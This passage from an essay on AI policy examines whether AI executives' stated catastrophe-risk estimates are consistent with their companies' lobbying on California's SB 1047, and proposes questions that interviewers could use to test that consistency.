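The simplest explanation is that the executive objected to one particular bill, not to binding rules in general. This fits Amodei in 2024 well, because Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted to SB 1047 in advance and became more favorable to the bill after getting many of them. Most opponents never gave anyone a way to check whether their objection was specific to the bill. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 asked for a different legislature to act rather than for different duties, so California's legislature could not have won its support by amending the bill. A legislator can test whether an objection is specific by asking for the changes in writing and then making some of them.

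Amodei also said in the Bloomberg interview that Anthropic lowers the chance of collapse more than it raises it. This is mostly a reason to build AI, though people sometimes mistake it for a reason to oppose rules. Suppose the risk would be 12 percent without Anthropic and is 10 percent with it. A law that brought every lab's models under better control and cut the risk to 8 percent would still be worth having, for Anthropic as much as for anyone else.

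The belief does support an objection to laws that would stop a careful lab while careless ones carried on. Readers can judge whether an executive is using it that way by whether the rules they propose would bind their own company, and whether outsiders can check that the company is as careful as it thinks. Amodei's proposed rules would bind Anthropic, and METR has at least begun to check how careful the company is.

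Executives' beliefs also change, so comparing a 2026 estimate with a 2024 position can suggest a contradiction that never existed. This is the main difficulty in assessing Altman. If executives stated an estimate each year and explained what had changed it, readers could see whether fear of the technology or the politics of the moment came first. Internal messages disclosed in lawsuits may eventually show this too.

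A company's position may not be its chief executive's own, because chief executives vary a lot in how responsible they are for their companies' lobbying. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so we can fairly treat Meta's position on SB 1047 as his. Musk has similar power over xAI. Altman has a board that once fired him, but it seems unlikely that OpenAI's strategy chief opposed a major bill against Altman's wishes. Hassabis is an employee of a much larger company whose lobbyists don't work for him, so Google's opposition to the bill is weak evidence of what he wanted. A public statement of disagreement would make an executive's own view clear, but executives rarely make one. That is a lot to ask of them, though it may be reasonable to expect it from someone who thinks the alternative might be extinction.

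In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) makes a good case that money doesn't explain AI leaders' warnings about risk. The leaders who give these warnings were saying the same things before they had AI companies, as Altman's blog shows, and experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at ten percent or more. The warnings also don't seem to help Amodei with his peers. Stan relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang and other executives questioned him about them at the White House lunch, and that he replied it was important to be honest.

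But this shows only that the fear is sincere, and the policy positions could still be self-interested. A person can honestly believe in a ten percent risk in 2015 and still let the company fight a bill in 2024 because it is inconvenient. Musk's record is consistent with either sincerity or self-interest. When he signed the 2023 letter, he had just incorporated xAI, which had no model yet and would have gained from a six-month halt at OpenAI. But he also supported SB 1047, which would have cost xAI money.

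The most informative cases are those in which a rule would hurt the company but the executive's stated belief supports it. Amodei says that withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release hurt Anthropic commercially. This is some evidence in his favor, though it would be stronger if it came from someone else.

The last possibility is that the executives never meant their estimates to guide decisions. Hinton, who gives one himself, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." Musk first gave his figure as the chance of AI going bad, then gave the same figure for annihilation. In July 2025 he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the chance that AI wouldn't turn out well, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." He may have been joking, but if he meant it, he was not weighing eight billion deaths against the cost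 of a testing law.

To find out whether an executive's risk estimate affects their position on a bill, an interviewer can ask for the chance of catastrophe if the bill passes and the chance if it doesn't. Someone who says 10 percent either way thinks the bill is useless, and can explain what it misses. Someone who says 11 percent with the bill and 10 percent without it thinks it would backfire, and should explain how. An executive who says 8 percent with the bill and 10 percent without it, but still opposes it, has to identify a harm as great as 160 million expected deaths, if catastrophe means that everyone dies. An executive who says "10 to 20 percent" on a podcast but can't say whether a law would raise or lower that figure probably wasn't using it to think about laws.
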